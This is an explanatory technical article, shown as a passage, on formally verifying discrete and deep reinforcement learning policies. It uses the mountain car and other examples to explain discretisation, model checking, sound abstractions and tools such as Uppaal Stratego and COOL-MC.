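# Verifying discrete and deep continuous reinforcement learning policies

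## Policies, state spaces and what it means to verify a controller

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for building controllers by trial and error. A program acts on a system, observes the result, receives a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. On hard tasks the controller is usually a neural network, which is a very long formula with no obvious place to look for a mistake. Tests help, but a thousand runs will almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a hundred thousand. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls the lack of rigorous guarantees a major barrier to deployment.

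Formal verification aims to prove those guarantees. A proof has to cover every case, and a controller that takes real-valued positions and speeds as input has infinitely many. One remedy is to make the number of cases finite, which is roughly what people mean by discretising a policy, although the word has several meanings and some of them don't help.

### The mountain car

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ giving the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi$, or controller, maps each state to an action. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) defines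 the goal of learning as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

A standard toy example is the mountain car. A car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on the hill to its right, but its engine is too weak to climb the slope directly, so it must first back up the opposite hill to gather speed. In Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, the version in a common library of test environments, the state is a position $p$ between −1.2 and 0.6 and a velocity $v$ between −0.07 and 0.07. There are three actions: push left, coast, push right ($a = -1, 0, 1$). At each step

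$$v' = v + 0.001\,a - 0.0025\cos(3p), \qquad p' = p + v'.$$

The car starts at rest at a position between −0.6 and −0.4. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the car reaches position 0.5 or 200 steps have passed, so the best policy is the one that reaches 0.5 in the fewest steps.

Tabular Q-learning solves such problems with a table. For each state $s$ and action $a$ the table holds a number $q(s,a)$, an estimate of the total future reward after taking $a$ in $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. After each step, with observed reward $r$ and next state $s'$, the program updates one entry:

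$$q(s,a) \leftarrow q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',a') - q(s,a)\,\right].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves. Suppose the entry is −20, the best entry in the next state is −18, $\alpha = 0.1$, and there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). The step's reward is −1, so the new estimate is −19, and the entry moves a tenth of the way there, to −19.9. Once learning stops, the policy takes the action with the highest entry in each row. *Reward Machines* (2020) restates the classic guarantee that the table converges to an optimal policy as long as the learner visits every state–action pair infinitely often, and adds that the method becomes impractical when the state space is large. The guarantee concerns only reward, so an optimal policy for a badly chosen reward can be as unsafe as any other.

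Position and velocity are real numbers, so a table cannot have a row for every state. One can divide the two ranges into a grid of, say, 100 by 100 cells and give all the states in a cell the same row. This weakens the guarantee, because two cars in the same cell may land in different cells after the same action, so the process over cells is no longer strictly Markov.

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which takes the exact position and velocity as input and outputs either a value for each action or the action itself. Training adjusts the network's weights instead of separate table entries, so what the network learns in one state carries over to nearby states, including states that never occurred in training. This makes deep continuous policies appealing, but it also means that nobody can check them row by row.

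### Five things called discretisation

Discretising the states means dividing the state space into cells and giving each cell one action, or one distribution over actions. The result is a discrete policy, a table with one row per cell. The granularity is the width of the cells in each dimension.

A designer can also keep the network and discretise its inputs. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021) does this for the mountain car. The exact state (0.19, 0.01) becomes the pair of intervals ([0, 0.2], [0, 0.02]), and the network receives only the intervals. All states in the cell defined by those intervals therefore get the same action. The network may be as opaque as before, but running it once per cell produces a table of its actions.

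Actions can also be discrete. Gymnasium's standard *Mountain Car* allows three actions, while *Mountain Car Continuous* lets the policy apply any force between −1 and 1. Having only a few actions makes some questions easier to pose, such as whether the network can ever output *left* in a given set of states. But there are still infinitely many states to check, and the border between the *left* region and the *right* region can be a very intricate curve.

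Time is a fourth candidate. Both versions of the car move in steps, while a real car moves continuously. Treating motion as a sequence of steps simplifies the calculation, but every starting point still has a different sequence. Steps can also hide a collision, because a fast vehicle may cross a thin obstacle between two of them.

Finally, engineers often use quantisation, which rounds a network's weights, for instance to 8-bit integers, to save memory and power. The rounded network still takes real-valued inputs.

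Discretising the states or the network inputs makes the set of decisions finite, but the number of cases must also be small enough to enumerate. Even without discretisation, a digital controller has finitely many possible inputs, because a computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, but these can still be too many to check. Two 32-bit numbers have about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ combinations, and checking just those within the mountain car's allowed ranges would take over a century at a billion checks per second.

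The car still has infinitely many possible states after either operation. A discrete policy gives one action per cell, but the car can be anywhere in that cell, and where it goes next depends on exactly where it was. Unless the environment itself has finitely many states, as a board game does, verification needs extra reasoning to connect the cells to the continuous motion.

### A claim with four parts

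A verification result applies only to a particular policy, model of the dynamics, set of starting states and property. It shows that the policy, acting on that model from any of those states, produces only behaviour with that property. If any of the four changes, the proof has to be redone.

The mountain car shows that a few starting positions can make a guarantee about all of them false. In *Verisig*, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) trained a small network (two hidden layers of 16 neurons) on the version with real-valued force, where reaching the flag earns 100 and using the engine reduces the reward slightly. They proved that the total reward is at least 90 from every start at rest between −0.59 and −0.40. The proof failed for the remaining starts, from −0.6 to −0.59, because a car that starts at exactly −0.6 scores 88.

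Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, then tested the verified controller on a car with a small random starting velocity. In 50 million simulations, the reward fell to 90 or below in about 1.6 of every 100,000 runs. The theorem was still correct, since it covered only cars that start at rest.

The model of the dynamics matters at least as much. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, verified a three-action mountain car whose engine can misfire by up to $w$ in either direction, where full throttle is 1. They proved that the car always reaches the top for $w$ up to 0.25. In simulations with the worst-case misfire, it still reached the top for any $w$ below 0.5, so it probably does so between those two values, but nobody has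 proved it. The engine in their model also has a strength of 0.0015, against 0.001 in Gymnasium's three-action version, so their proof does not apply to the Gymnasium environment.

In traffic, a difference in the model can have much worse consequences. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) examines a driving network trained in a simulator where the car in front very rarely brakes hard. When the front car did brake hard, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 cases. Proving the network safe under gentle braking would not have prevented these crashes.

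A policy can change without being retrained. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a mountain car network that earlier work had verified on the true position and velocity, but replaces the true position with an estimate that a second network computes from camera images. For verification, the two networks and the camera together form a new policy, which needs a new guarantee.

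"Verifying the mountain car" refers to different properties in different papers. Julian and Kochenderfer prove that the car reaches the top from every possible state. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) requires the car to reach the top within 110 steps, and estimates during the run how far the assumptions behind the proof still hold. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) requires the car to reach the top within a chosen number of steps from a chosen interval of starts.

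### One decision or the whole run

Properties come in two kinds. A step-wise property constrains a single decision, without regard to what follows. It specifies a set $X$ of inputs and a set $Y$ of forbidden outputs, and the policy $\pi$ violates it if $\pi(x) \in Y$ for some $x \in X$. In an example from Marzari and colleagues, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, and the network must not output "forward" for any sensor readings close to that situation. This property does not involve a model of the robot's motion, so the dynamics part of the four-part claim is empty.

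A closed-loop property constrains the system's whole trajectory under the policy. For example, it may require that from every start in $X_0$, the state $s_t$ lies outside the unsafe set at every time $t$. Such a property is harder to verify because the dynamics are difficult to specify precisely and the proof has to cover arbitrarily many steps (*Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, 2021).

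A run can be unsafe even if every decision in it follows a step-wise safety rule. Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 6 metres per second. Each second, it either holds its speed or brakes, which cuts its speed by 2 metres per second, and then it moves. The rule is to brake whenever the wall is nearer than the distance the car would cover in the next second. The car follows this rule by holding its speed at 20, 14 and 8 metres from the wall. At 2 metres it brakes, as the rule requires, but it is still moving at 4 metres per second and hits the wall. The car needed 4 + 2 = 6 metres to stop, so 8 metres was the last point at which braking would have worked, but the rule does not account for stopping distance.

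In the mountain car problem, by contrast, the policy "always push right" pushes the car toward the flag in every state but can still fail to get it there. Under Gymnasium's equations, a car that starts at rest at position −0.5 climbs to about −0.27, rolls back, and repeats this forever.

The designer in the wall example can fix the problem by deriving the rule from the dynamics (brake as soon as one more second at the current speed would leave less than the stopping distance). Compliance at every step then does imply safety. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) argues for building the closed-loop model first and using it to determine which outputs are safe. Most tools do not analyse multi-step behaviour; only three entries in the survey's overview table of verification methods do. A reader told that a policy "has been verified" therefore needs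 to know which kind of property was proved.

### How a model checker searches

Once the states are finite, a model checker can answer closed-loop questions by search. A finite transition system is a set of states with arrows between them, and a fixed policy keeps only the arrows for the actions it chooses. The model checker starts with a list of the initial states. It repeatedly takes a state off the list, stops if that state is a failure, and otherwise adds every successor it has not already found. If it reaches a failure, the path that led there is a counterexample, which an engineer can replay. If the list becomes empty, the search has visited every reachable state and found no failure.

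The second outcome proves that the system never reaches a failure, however long it runs, even though the search was finite. The visited states include every start state, no arrow leads from them to an unvisited state, and none of them is a failure.

For a continuous system, the states of the model are cells. Julian and Kochenderfer first determine every action the network could output within each cell. They then compute a region that contains every point the car could reach in one step from anywhere in the cell with any of those actions. Finally, they draw an arrow from that cell to every cell the region touches. The model is an over-approximation, which means that every real trajectory follows the arrows, but some paths along the arrows correspond to no real trajectory. If no path reaches a failure cell, then no real trajectory does either. This makes the method sound, meaning that an unsafe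 system never passes verification.

Dividing the state space into cells can produce false alarms. A path through the cells may enter a cell at its left edge and leave as though from its right edge, which no real car can do. A failure at the end of such a path is a spurious counterexample. In the mountain car problem, a nearly stationary car moves so little in one step that the region of next states overlaps the cell it came from. The model then has an arrow from that cell to itself, so a car in the model can stay there forever, while a real car would slowly leave. Julian and Kochenderfer split such cells until the self-arrows disappeared, most finely where the velocity is close to zero, and ended up with 341,523 cells. Starting from all of them at once, the set of reachable cells shrank step by step until only the top of the hill was left.

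A method is complete if it settles every case, proving every safe system safe and reporting only real counterexamples. The search above is complete for the finite model but not for the car. Julian and Kochenderfer did the first of the three steps, finding the actions possible in each cell, in three ways that can be compared cleanly.

| Method | Cell–action pairs found | Time in seconds | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
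| 100 random samples per cell | 344,126 | 173 | missed one action |
| ReluVal, a network verifier | 344,127 | 73 | none |
| Reluplex, a network verifier | 344,130 | 57,360 | three spurious actions just outside the cell borders |

The three extra actions are harmless to soundness, since they only add arrows. The single missing one is fatal. Somewhere in one cell the network gives an action for which the model has no arrow, and a "proof" on that model would be a proof about a slightly different controller. Sampling got 344,126 out of 344,127 right and still doesn't count as verification. (It was also slower than ReluVal.)

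The same asymmetry applies when verifying single decisions. A tool computes an over-approximation of the network's possible outputs for a set of inputs. If this over-approximation does not overlap the forbidden set, the policy is safe on those inputs. If it lies wholly inside the forbidden set, a violation is certain. If it overlaps only partly, the result is undecided, and the tool usually splits the inputs into smaller sets and tries again. Marzari and colleagues point out that the number of splits can grow exponentially in the worst case.

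### The probability of failure within k steps

Where the dynamics are random, yes or no is often the wrong answer. A robot on a wet floor can always slip, and the useful question is how often. With the policy fixed, the decision process becomes a Markov chain, in which $T(s,s')$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains (Extended Version)*, give the standard recursion. Write $F$ for the set of failure states and $p_k(s)$ for the probability of reaching $F$ within $k$ steps from $s$. Then $p_k(s) = 1$ for every $s$ in $F$, and for every other state

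$$p_0(s) = 0, \qquad p_{k+1}(s) = \sum_{s'} T(s,s')\, p_k(s').$$

Let a robot have three states: steady, skidding and crashed. From steady it stays steady with probability 0.90, starts to skid with 0.09 and crashes with 0.01. From skidding it recovers with probability 0.5, keeps skidding with 0.3 and crashes with 0.2. Within one step the chance of a crash is 0.01 from steady and 0.2 from skidding. Within two steps, from steady, it is

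$$0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.09 \times 0.2 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.037.$$

Doubling the one-step risk gives an estimate of 0.02. This leaves out runs that skid first and then crash, which account for nearly half of the true risk and can't be found by inspecting the steady state alone. Over unlimited time, this robot is certain to crash, so requirements of this kind usually include a step limit.

The calculation needs one pass over the transitions for each step. A checker can also limit it to the states reachable within $k$ steps, which the procedure in *On-the-fly Probabilistic Model Checking* (2014) collects first. If a network could output several actions within a cell, the checker can take the worst of them at each step. This gives an upper bound on the probability of failure, provided the transition probabilities between cells are correct or err on the pessimistic side.

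### Two routes, and what a proof leaves unexplained

There are two main ways to arrive at a finite set of cases. A designer can divide the state space into cells before training, learn an action for each cell, and check the resulting table. The verified policy is then the one that runs, but control is coarse and the number of cells multiplies with each added state variable. Alternatively, a designer can train a network on real-valued states and discretise afterwards, by rounding the network's inputs, by building a model of cells around the unchanged network, or by policy extraction, which fits a simpler policy, such as a decision tree, to imitate the network. This keeps the freedom of deep learning during training, but the proof may apply to a stand-in rather than to the network itself, a problem the first approach avoids.

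Julian and Kochenderfer first solved their car problem on a grid of 100 positions by 100 velocities, then trained a network to reproduce the resulting values. To verify the network, they covered the state space with cells again. The network chose the same action as the grid policy 97.8% of the time, so a proof about the grid policy would not have applied to the network. Their proof for the network used 34 times as many cells as the original grid had points.

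Discrete policies are mostly too large for people to understand, so interpretability is rarely a reason to consider them safer. A model checker can easily visit every row of a million-row table that no person could make sense of. Julian and Kochenderfer's second example, an aircraft collision avoidance system, has 3.65 million cells. Marzari and colleagues report a similar problem with methods that compute exactly where a network violates a property, because the output is often split into so many fragments that it fills the memory and is hard to interpret.

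A policy is verifiable if a procedure can decide whether it has a stated property, and interpretable if a person can follow why it acts as it does. A policy can be interpretable without having been verified. For example, "push in the direction in which the car is already moving" is an easy-to-understand policy for mountain car, and it is complete except for the moment when the car stands still. Determining whether it brings the car to the flag within 200 steps from every permitted start still requires analyzing the closed loop.

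## Learning a policy on a grid of states and checking it

To learn a discrete policy and check it, the designer has to

1. choose the cells, so that none straddles the border of the unsafe set (a partly unsafe cell has to count as unsafe throughout);
2. compute successors, meaning every cell the system could occupy one step after starting anywhere in a given cell under a given action;
3. learn the table, by Q-learning or a similar method;
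4. build the finite model under the learned policy;
5. search that model for a path from a starting cell to an unsafe one;
6. refine, if the search finds such a path.

To refine the grid, the designer first replays the counterexample path on real states. If some real state follows it to the end, the policy is unsafe and the table needs a different action somewhere along the path. If none does, the counterexample is spurious, and the designer splits cells along the path and recomputes successors. This loop is not guaranteed to end.

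A designer can also learn the table first, from simulated runs, and then compute successors for only the action it chooses in each cell, instead of every action. A missing successor can let an unsafe table pass the check, whereas poor learning can only make the table perform badly or fail the check.

### Transitions that cell centres miss

A common shortcut uses the centre of each cell to represent the whole cell. The program applies the action to the centre, looks up the cell that contains the resulting state, and continues from the centre of that cell. Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud (2024), in *How to discretize continuous state-action spaces in Q-learning*, point out that a real trajectory from elsewhere in the cell may land in a different cell. They call this a reachability mismatch, and it distorts the learned values and the policy.

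Take a system with one state variable $x$, cells of width 1, and an unsafe set $x \ge 3$. In the cells [1,2) and [2,3) the learned action gives

$$x' = 1.5 + 2(x - 1.5),$$

which doubles the distance from 1.5. The centre of [1,2) is 1.5 itself, and it stays put. In the centre-only model a system that starts in [1,2) remains there forever, so the table looks safe. A real system at 1.9 goes to 2.3 and then to 3.1.

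Every start in the upper half of the cell eventually fails, with a start at 1.51 failing after eight steps. Training on cell centres would not reveal this, because a run that starts at 1.5 never visits [2,3), so the table's action for that interval keeps its initial value.

Smaller cells don't reliably expose the danger. Cutting each cell in half does, because the centre 1.75 moves to 2, and the centre of the cell it lands in moves to 3. But cutting each cell into thirds leaves a middle cell with the same centre, 1.5, and that cell still looks safe.

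A sound abstraction accounts for every point in a cell. The points of [1,2) land in [0.5,2.5), which overlaps [0,1), [1,2) and [2,3), so the model has three arrows from [1,2). The points of [2,3) land in [2.5,4.5), which overlaps the unsafe cell [3,4). The search finds the path [1,2), [2,3), [3,4), and the run from 1.9 shows that the system can follow it.

Suppose two other actions move the system exactly one unit left or right. Choosing "left" in [2,3) and "right" in [0,1) repairs the table, because both cells then lead only to [1,2). The search now visits three cells and finds no arrow from them to any other cell, which proves that a system starting in [1,2) stays below 3 forever.

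### One table for the worst case and one for the best

Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud build such an abstraction from a bound on how fast nearby states move apart. The dynamics $f$ are Lipschitz with constant $L_f$ if two states at distance $d$ are never more than $L_f d$ apart one step later under the same action. A second constant $L_a$ similarly bounds how far apart two different actions can send the same state. They divide the states into cells of width $\eta$ and the actions into intervals of width $\mu$. For each cell and action interval, the method computes where the cell's centre goes under the interval's middle action, adds a margin of $L_f\eta + L_a\mu$ in every direction, and draws an arrow to each cell that the enlarged region touches.

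This margin is larger than necessary; half the cell width would be enough, because no point in a cell is further than that from its centre. In the example, $L_f = 2$ and $\eta = 1$, so the rule gives [−0.5,3.5] instead of [0.5,2.5). It therefore adds an arrow from [1,2) to the unsafe cell, although no real state in [1,2) can move there in one step.

In the resulting nondeterministic model, an action leads to a set of possible cells, with no probabilities attached. The model is related to the real system by alternating simulation, which means that for every action the model allows in a cell, the real system has a matching action in each state of that cell, and the model has a transition to every cell that the matching action could reach. A policy that avoids failure on every path of the model therefore also avoids failure on the real system.

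Ordinary Q-learning updates an entry from a single next state. Here there are several, so the method keeps two tables. Write $\Delta(s,a)$ for the set of possible next cells, and $\underline{g}$ and $\overline{g}$ for the smallest and largest reward anywhere in the cell. Once learning has converged, the tables satisfy

$$\underline{q}(s,a) = \underline{g}(s,a) + \gamma \min_{s' \in \Delta(s,a)} \max_{a'} \underline{q}(s',a'),$$

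$$\overline{q}(s,a) = \overline{g}(s,a) + \gamma \max_{s' \in \Delta(s,a)} \max_{a'} \overline{q}(s',a').$$

Each update to the lower table uses the worst possible successor, and each update to the upper table uses the best. The true value of every real state in the cell lies between the cell's two entries, provided the initial entries also bound it. Either table yields a policy, and the lower table's is the cautious choice.

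The gap between the tables measures what the discretisation costs. Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud bound it by a constant times $\eta$ plus another constant times $\mu$. Leaving out the terms for actions, the first constant follows the recursion

$$L^{(k)} = L_g + \gamma L_f L^{(k-1)},$$

where $L_g$ is the Lipschitz constant of the reward and $k$ counts the rounds of updates. If $\gamma L_f$ is below 1, the constant settles at $L_g/(1-\gamma L_f)$, and halving the cells halves the bound. If $\gamma L_f$ is above 1, which happens in the example for any discount factor above one half, the constant grows with every round, and longer training calls for finer cells.

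The program needs the dynamics $f$ and its constants before learning starts. The state and action sets must be closed and bounded, and the reward must be Lipschitz. The derivation of the gap bound also assumes that nearby states have nearby actions because the action set is bounded, but boundedness doesn't imply this. Two mountain cars can be in arbitrarily close states while one pushes left and the other right. The ordering of the two tables doesn't depend on this step, so measuring the gap in the finished tables is safer than predicting it.

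They tried the method on the mountain car problem, with forces between −1 and 1 and the goal at position 0.6. On a grid of 160 by 160 cells, the policies from both tables drove the car to the top. They then measured the largest difference between the tables for several grids, at a discount factor of 0.5.

| Number of actions | 40 cells per dimension | 80 cells | 160 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.11 | 1.27 |
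| 6 | 1.99 | 1.83 | 1.14 |
| 12 | 1.98 | 1.18 | 0.86 |

The gap mostly shrinks as the cells get smaller, although with three actions it rises from 1.11 to 1.27. The two policies also disagree in a smaller share of cells on finer grids. But the bounds are very loose. With a reward of −1 per step and this discount factor, every true value lies between −2 and 0, so a gap of 2 is uninformative, and even the smallest gap covers more than 40% of that range.

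Learning had probably not converged either. Both tables include the same −1 reward for the current step and differ only in the discounted next value, so converged tables could differ by at most 1, but eight of the nine gaps are larger. The theoretical bound also doesn't strictly apply here, because the reward jumps from −1 to 0 at the goal and so isn't Lipschitz.

The constants also need checking. The study uses $L_f = 1.0025$ for the car, which is too small, because two cars that differ by $d$ in both position and velocity are $2d$ apart in position one step later. The margin is wide enough to cover the error on this grid. With a tighter margin, a constant that is too small would leave out arrows and make the proof unsound.

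The second test is the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system that tends to swing back and forth indefinitely. The controller has to bring it to rest at the origin. A policy learned on cell centres kept oscillating and never passed through the origin, while the policy learned on the abstraction reached it. The step size probably explains much of the difference. In one step the position changes by 0.01 times the velocity, and the cells are 0.05 wide. Each step in the centre-only model starts from a cell's centre, so the position never changes unless the speed exceeds 2.5.

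Neither test checks a safety property. A designer could use the lower table to argue for safety by setting the reward to −1 for entering the unsafe set and 0 otherwise. A lower value of exactly 0 would then mean that even the worst-case run never enters the unsafe set. But if the table starts at 0, entries the learner has never updated are also 0, so the designer would still need to search the finite model.

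### Spending cells where they matter

A grid with 160 cells per dimension has 25,600 cells for the mountain car, which has two state variables, and almost 17 trillion for a system with six. Many of these cells are wasted on regions where the policy assigns the same action to all neighbouring cells.

*Teaching Stratego to Play Ball* (Jaeger, Jensen and colleagues, 2019) describes how Uppaal Stratego, a tool from Aalborg University for designing controllers of timed and random systems, creates its cells during learning. Each action starts with one cell covering the whole state space. For every cell, the program keeps one candidate cut per dimension and records the mean, variance and number of the cost estimates on either side. It makes the cut when two statistical tests repeatedly indicate that the sides differ, so cells become small only where the action's cost varies.

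The tool can learn the costs by Q-learning, which updates each estimate directly from the sampled runs, or by M-learning, which first estimates the transition probabilities and costs between cells and then computes the values from those. Jaeger and colleagues compared both with the best of Stratego's older algorithms, repeating each experiment 50 times. The table gives the median cost after 10,000 training runs (lower is better).

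| Task | Q-learning | M-learning | Older algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one ball bouncing | 40 | 39 | 160 |
| Keep three balls bouncing | 128 | 250 | 9,283 |
| Floor heating, first version | 278 | 267 | 310 |
| Highway with three cars | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| Highway with overtaking, four cars | 22 | 12 | 71 |

Adaptive cells perform clearly better on most tasks. The older algorithms do slightly better on the three-car highway, although their median cost there rose from 0 after 100 training runs to 6 after 10,000. Q-learning took 50 to 70% as long as the older algorithms.

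Jaeger and colleagues leave a comparison with neural networks to future work, along with verifying the learned policies. Verification might need quite different cells, because Stratego splits cells where costs differ, while a model checker needs small cells where the successors of a single cell spread out. Each action also has its own partition, so building a table with one action per cell requires overlaying the partitions, which produces more cells than any one of them has.

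Cell borders can also come from the simulator's code. Symbolic execution runs a program with symbols in place of numbers and collects the conditions under which the program takes each branch. In *Testing and Symbolic Analysis For Reinforcement Learning*, Ghaffari (2024) applies it to the environment to partition the state space before learning. For a car driving at a wall, simulating one second yields the condition "the wall is nearer than the distance covered in this second", and simulating more seconds yields conditions that involve the stopping distance. These borders slope across the space of positions and speeds, so a grid of boxes could only approximate them in steps. In Ghaffari's experiments, the success rate was on average 27% better than the baseline, and in most cases the method needed over 45% fewer cells. The main motive was to keep policies explainable by using tables instead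 of deep networks.

### When finer cells close the gap

Coarse cells can leave very wide bounds even on tiny problems. In an example from Jaeger and colleagues, a clock has a value between 0 and 10, and every jump incurs a cost until the clock passes 9. Before each random jump, the controller can either reset the clock for free or keep its current value at a cost of 15. The best policy has a total cost of about 48. With the three cells [0,5], (5,9] and (9,10], the guaranteed lower and upper bounds on that cost are 23.6 and 152.

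Jaeger and Larsen, in *Reinforcement learning for discretized Euclidean MDPs*, work out when such bounds converge. They treat the uncertainty inside a cell as an adversary that picks the system's exact position. An adversary that minimizes cost gives a lower bound on the true cost, and one that maximizes it gives an upper bound. If future costs are discounted, the bounds meet as the cells shrink, provided that nearby states have nearly the same probability distribution over next states. Smooth random noise usually ensures this. The standard mountain car has no noise, so two cars that start slightly apart land at different points with certainty, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

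Without discounting, finer cells may not help at all. The Aalborg group conjectured in 2020 that they always would for continuous systems, but Jaeger and Larsen give a counterexample. In it, a random walk eventually enters either a region on the left or one on the right, and never leaves. If a cell straddles the edge of the right-hand region, the finite model can let the system leave that region, and every run then eventually ends up on the left, however narrow the cell is. If the right-hand region represents a crash, the lower bound on the probability of crashing is therefore zero for every such grid, although the true probability is positive.

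This matters for verification because the probability of ever failing is undiscounted. Placing a cell border exactly on the edge of the region stops this particular leak. Limiting the number of steps also restores convergence, as Jaeger and colleagues had shown for systems with continuous transition probabilities and costs.

The theory gives no rule for how fine the cells must be to reach a given accuracy. In a toy problem where an agent makes noisy moves in a square of side 2, Jaeger and Larsen found that the learned costs barely changed once the cells were 0.05 wide (1,600 cells). The adversaries that provably bound the cost depend on the optimal solution, which isn't known in advance. In practice, Jaeger and Larsen use the lowest-cost and highest-cost points of each cell, which are likely to bracket the true cost but aren't guaranteed to. Stratego has been applied to traffic lights, floor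 heating, heat pumps and fleets of mobile robots, mainly to find low-cost policies.

### Neural policies in finite environments

Some environments, such as a board game or a maintenance plan with yearly inspections, already have finitely many states. They don't need to be divided into cells, and no successor state is missed because the model lists the exact outcomes of every action. The policy doesn't have to be a table either. If only 30,000 states can occur, one can run a neural network on each of them.

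Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, built a tool on this idea. It connects reinforcement learning with Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems. Starting from the initial state, it runs the network to get an action, adds every state that this action can lead to, along with the probabilities, and does the same for each new state until none is left. The result is the Markov chain of this policy in this environment, from which Storm computes the probability of failure. If the policy picks its actions at random, the transition probabilities are averages over the actions. Gross (2025), in *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies*, gives the formula

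$$P^{\pi}(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a).$$

The method doesn't approximate the network, so the network's size and architecture affect only the time each run takes. The number of reachable states limits the method, as the 2022 experiments on a laptop with 8 GB of memory show.

| Environment | States in the full model | States under the policy | Building time (s) | Checking time (s) |
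|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 5 | under 1 |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 3,106 | 226 |
| Collision avoidance, 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 3,909 | 314 |
| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 6,619 | failed |

The taxi policy confines the system to 3% of its states. In the collision task, where an agent has to avoid two obstacles on a grid, the policy rules out almost no states. The numbers of states under the policy are exactly $10^6$, $11^6$ and $12^6$ for the three grid sizes, so every combination of the three positions can occur. Fixing the actions still cuts the transitions on the smallest grid from 119 million to 29 million. Storm ran out of memory on the full model but could handle the chain induced by the policy.

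Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, a later paper with the same main title, applies the tool to the upkeep of three bridges over 20 years. Each year a network with four hidden layers of 512 neurons chooses among 63 affordable combinations of repairs. The full model has 156,579 states and 51 million transitions, while the chain for bridge failure has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, and took 51 seconds to build and check. The probability that some bridge fails is 3.55%. The best possible policy would bring it to zero. (The deterioration rates are artificial, so the figures don't apply to real bridges.)

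The same method can reveal why a policy fails. Gross fed the bridge network a year between 16 and 19, whatever the actual year, and recomputed the chain. The failure probability rose to 7.5%. The network had evidently learned to neglect maintenance towards the end, because failures after year 20 don't affect the reward. Reporting the first bridge's condition on three levels instead of ten made almost no difference.

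If the full model fits in memory, as it does for the bridges, a model checker can compute an optimal policy directly. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) includes policy extraction in its tutorial. The hospital model in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) is also small enough for this approach. Checking a network's policy instead makes sense when the full model is too large for memory but the part the policy can reach fits, or when somebody already has a network and wants to know how good it is.

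Since the checker only needs an action for each state, the policy can come from anywhere. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the method to language models that choose the actions themselves. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, has a language model write the weights of a small network directly, without training. This works because a network can represent rules about whole numbers exactly. For an integer $f$ and a threshold $c$, for instance,

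$$\max(0, f-c+1) - \max(0, f-c)$$

equals 1 if $f \ge c$ and 0 otherwise, and further neurons can combine such tests into rules. In all 18 runs, with two language models and three environments, the written policy reached the highest probability of success that any policy could achieve.

One of Gross's further runs shows why the final check matters. The language model edited the policy's weights to match a list of optimal actions more closely. Agreement rose to 98.4%, but the edited policy broke the task's safety requirement about fuel reserves. After one round of feedback from the model checker, the policy met the requirement again.

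The results hold for the policy exactly as the checker ran it. When a network picks an unavailable action, COOL-MC substitutes the first available one in alphabetical order, so a deployed controller must follow the same rule to be the same policy. The policy must also be memoryless, choosing its action from the current state alone. Gross and colleagues let users train in one environment and verify in another, with no formal link between the two, so the designer must make sure they match.

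This is hardest when the real system is continuous. One can always build a finite model of a moving car by rounding its position and speed after every step, and COOL-MC will compute an exact probability for that model. But the model follows only the cell centres, so that probability can be as wrong for the real car as the answer was for the system that seemed to stay at 1.5.

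## Training a neural network on discretised states

Tabular Q-learning becomes impractical on fine grids. *Learning on Abstract Domains* divides the mountain car's states into cells 0.00001 wide in position and 0.000001 wide in velocity. That makes 180,000 × 140,000, or about 25 billion, cells, most of which training would never visit. A neural network can generalise from the visited cells to the rest. If it receives only the cell, not the exact state, it is a function from finitely many cells to actions, so a verifier can run it on every cell the search reaches.

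This method rounds the network's inputs from the first training step, rather than only after training, so the network can adapt to the rounding.

### Cells as inputs

The method adds one step to ordinary training: the program replaces the exact state with the intervals of its cell before the network chooses an action. The network needs two inputs per variable, the lower and the upper bound, so the mountain car network has four inputs instead of two. (With cells of equal size the upper bound is redundant, but it becomes useful once sizes differ.)

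The action then moves the exact state, not the centre of the cell. Training runs therefore pass through many points in a cell and can't get stuck at a centre like the system that stayed at 1.5. Nothing else changes, so the step fits into most learning algorithms. *Learning on Abstract Domains* uses it with deep Q-learning, which replaces the Q-table with a network, and with DDPG and PPO, two standard algorithms that can produce real-valued actions.

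### From one cell to its successors

The verifier uses the same cells as the network. For a cell $\mathbf{s}$ with bounds $l_i$ and $u_i$ in dimension $i$, it runs the network once to get the action $a$. If $f_i(s,a)$ is the change in variable $i$ during one step from state $s$, the next value of that variable lies between

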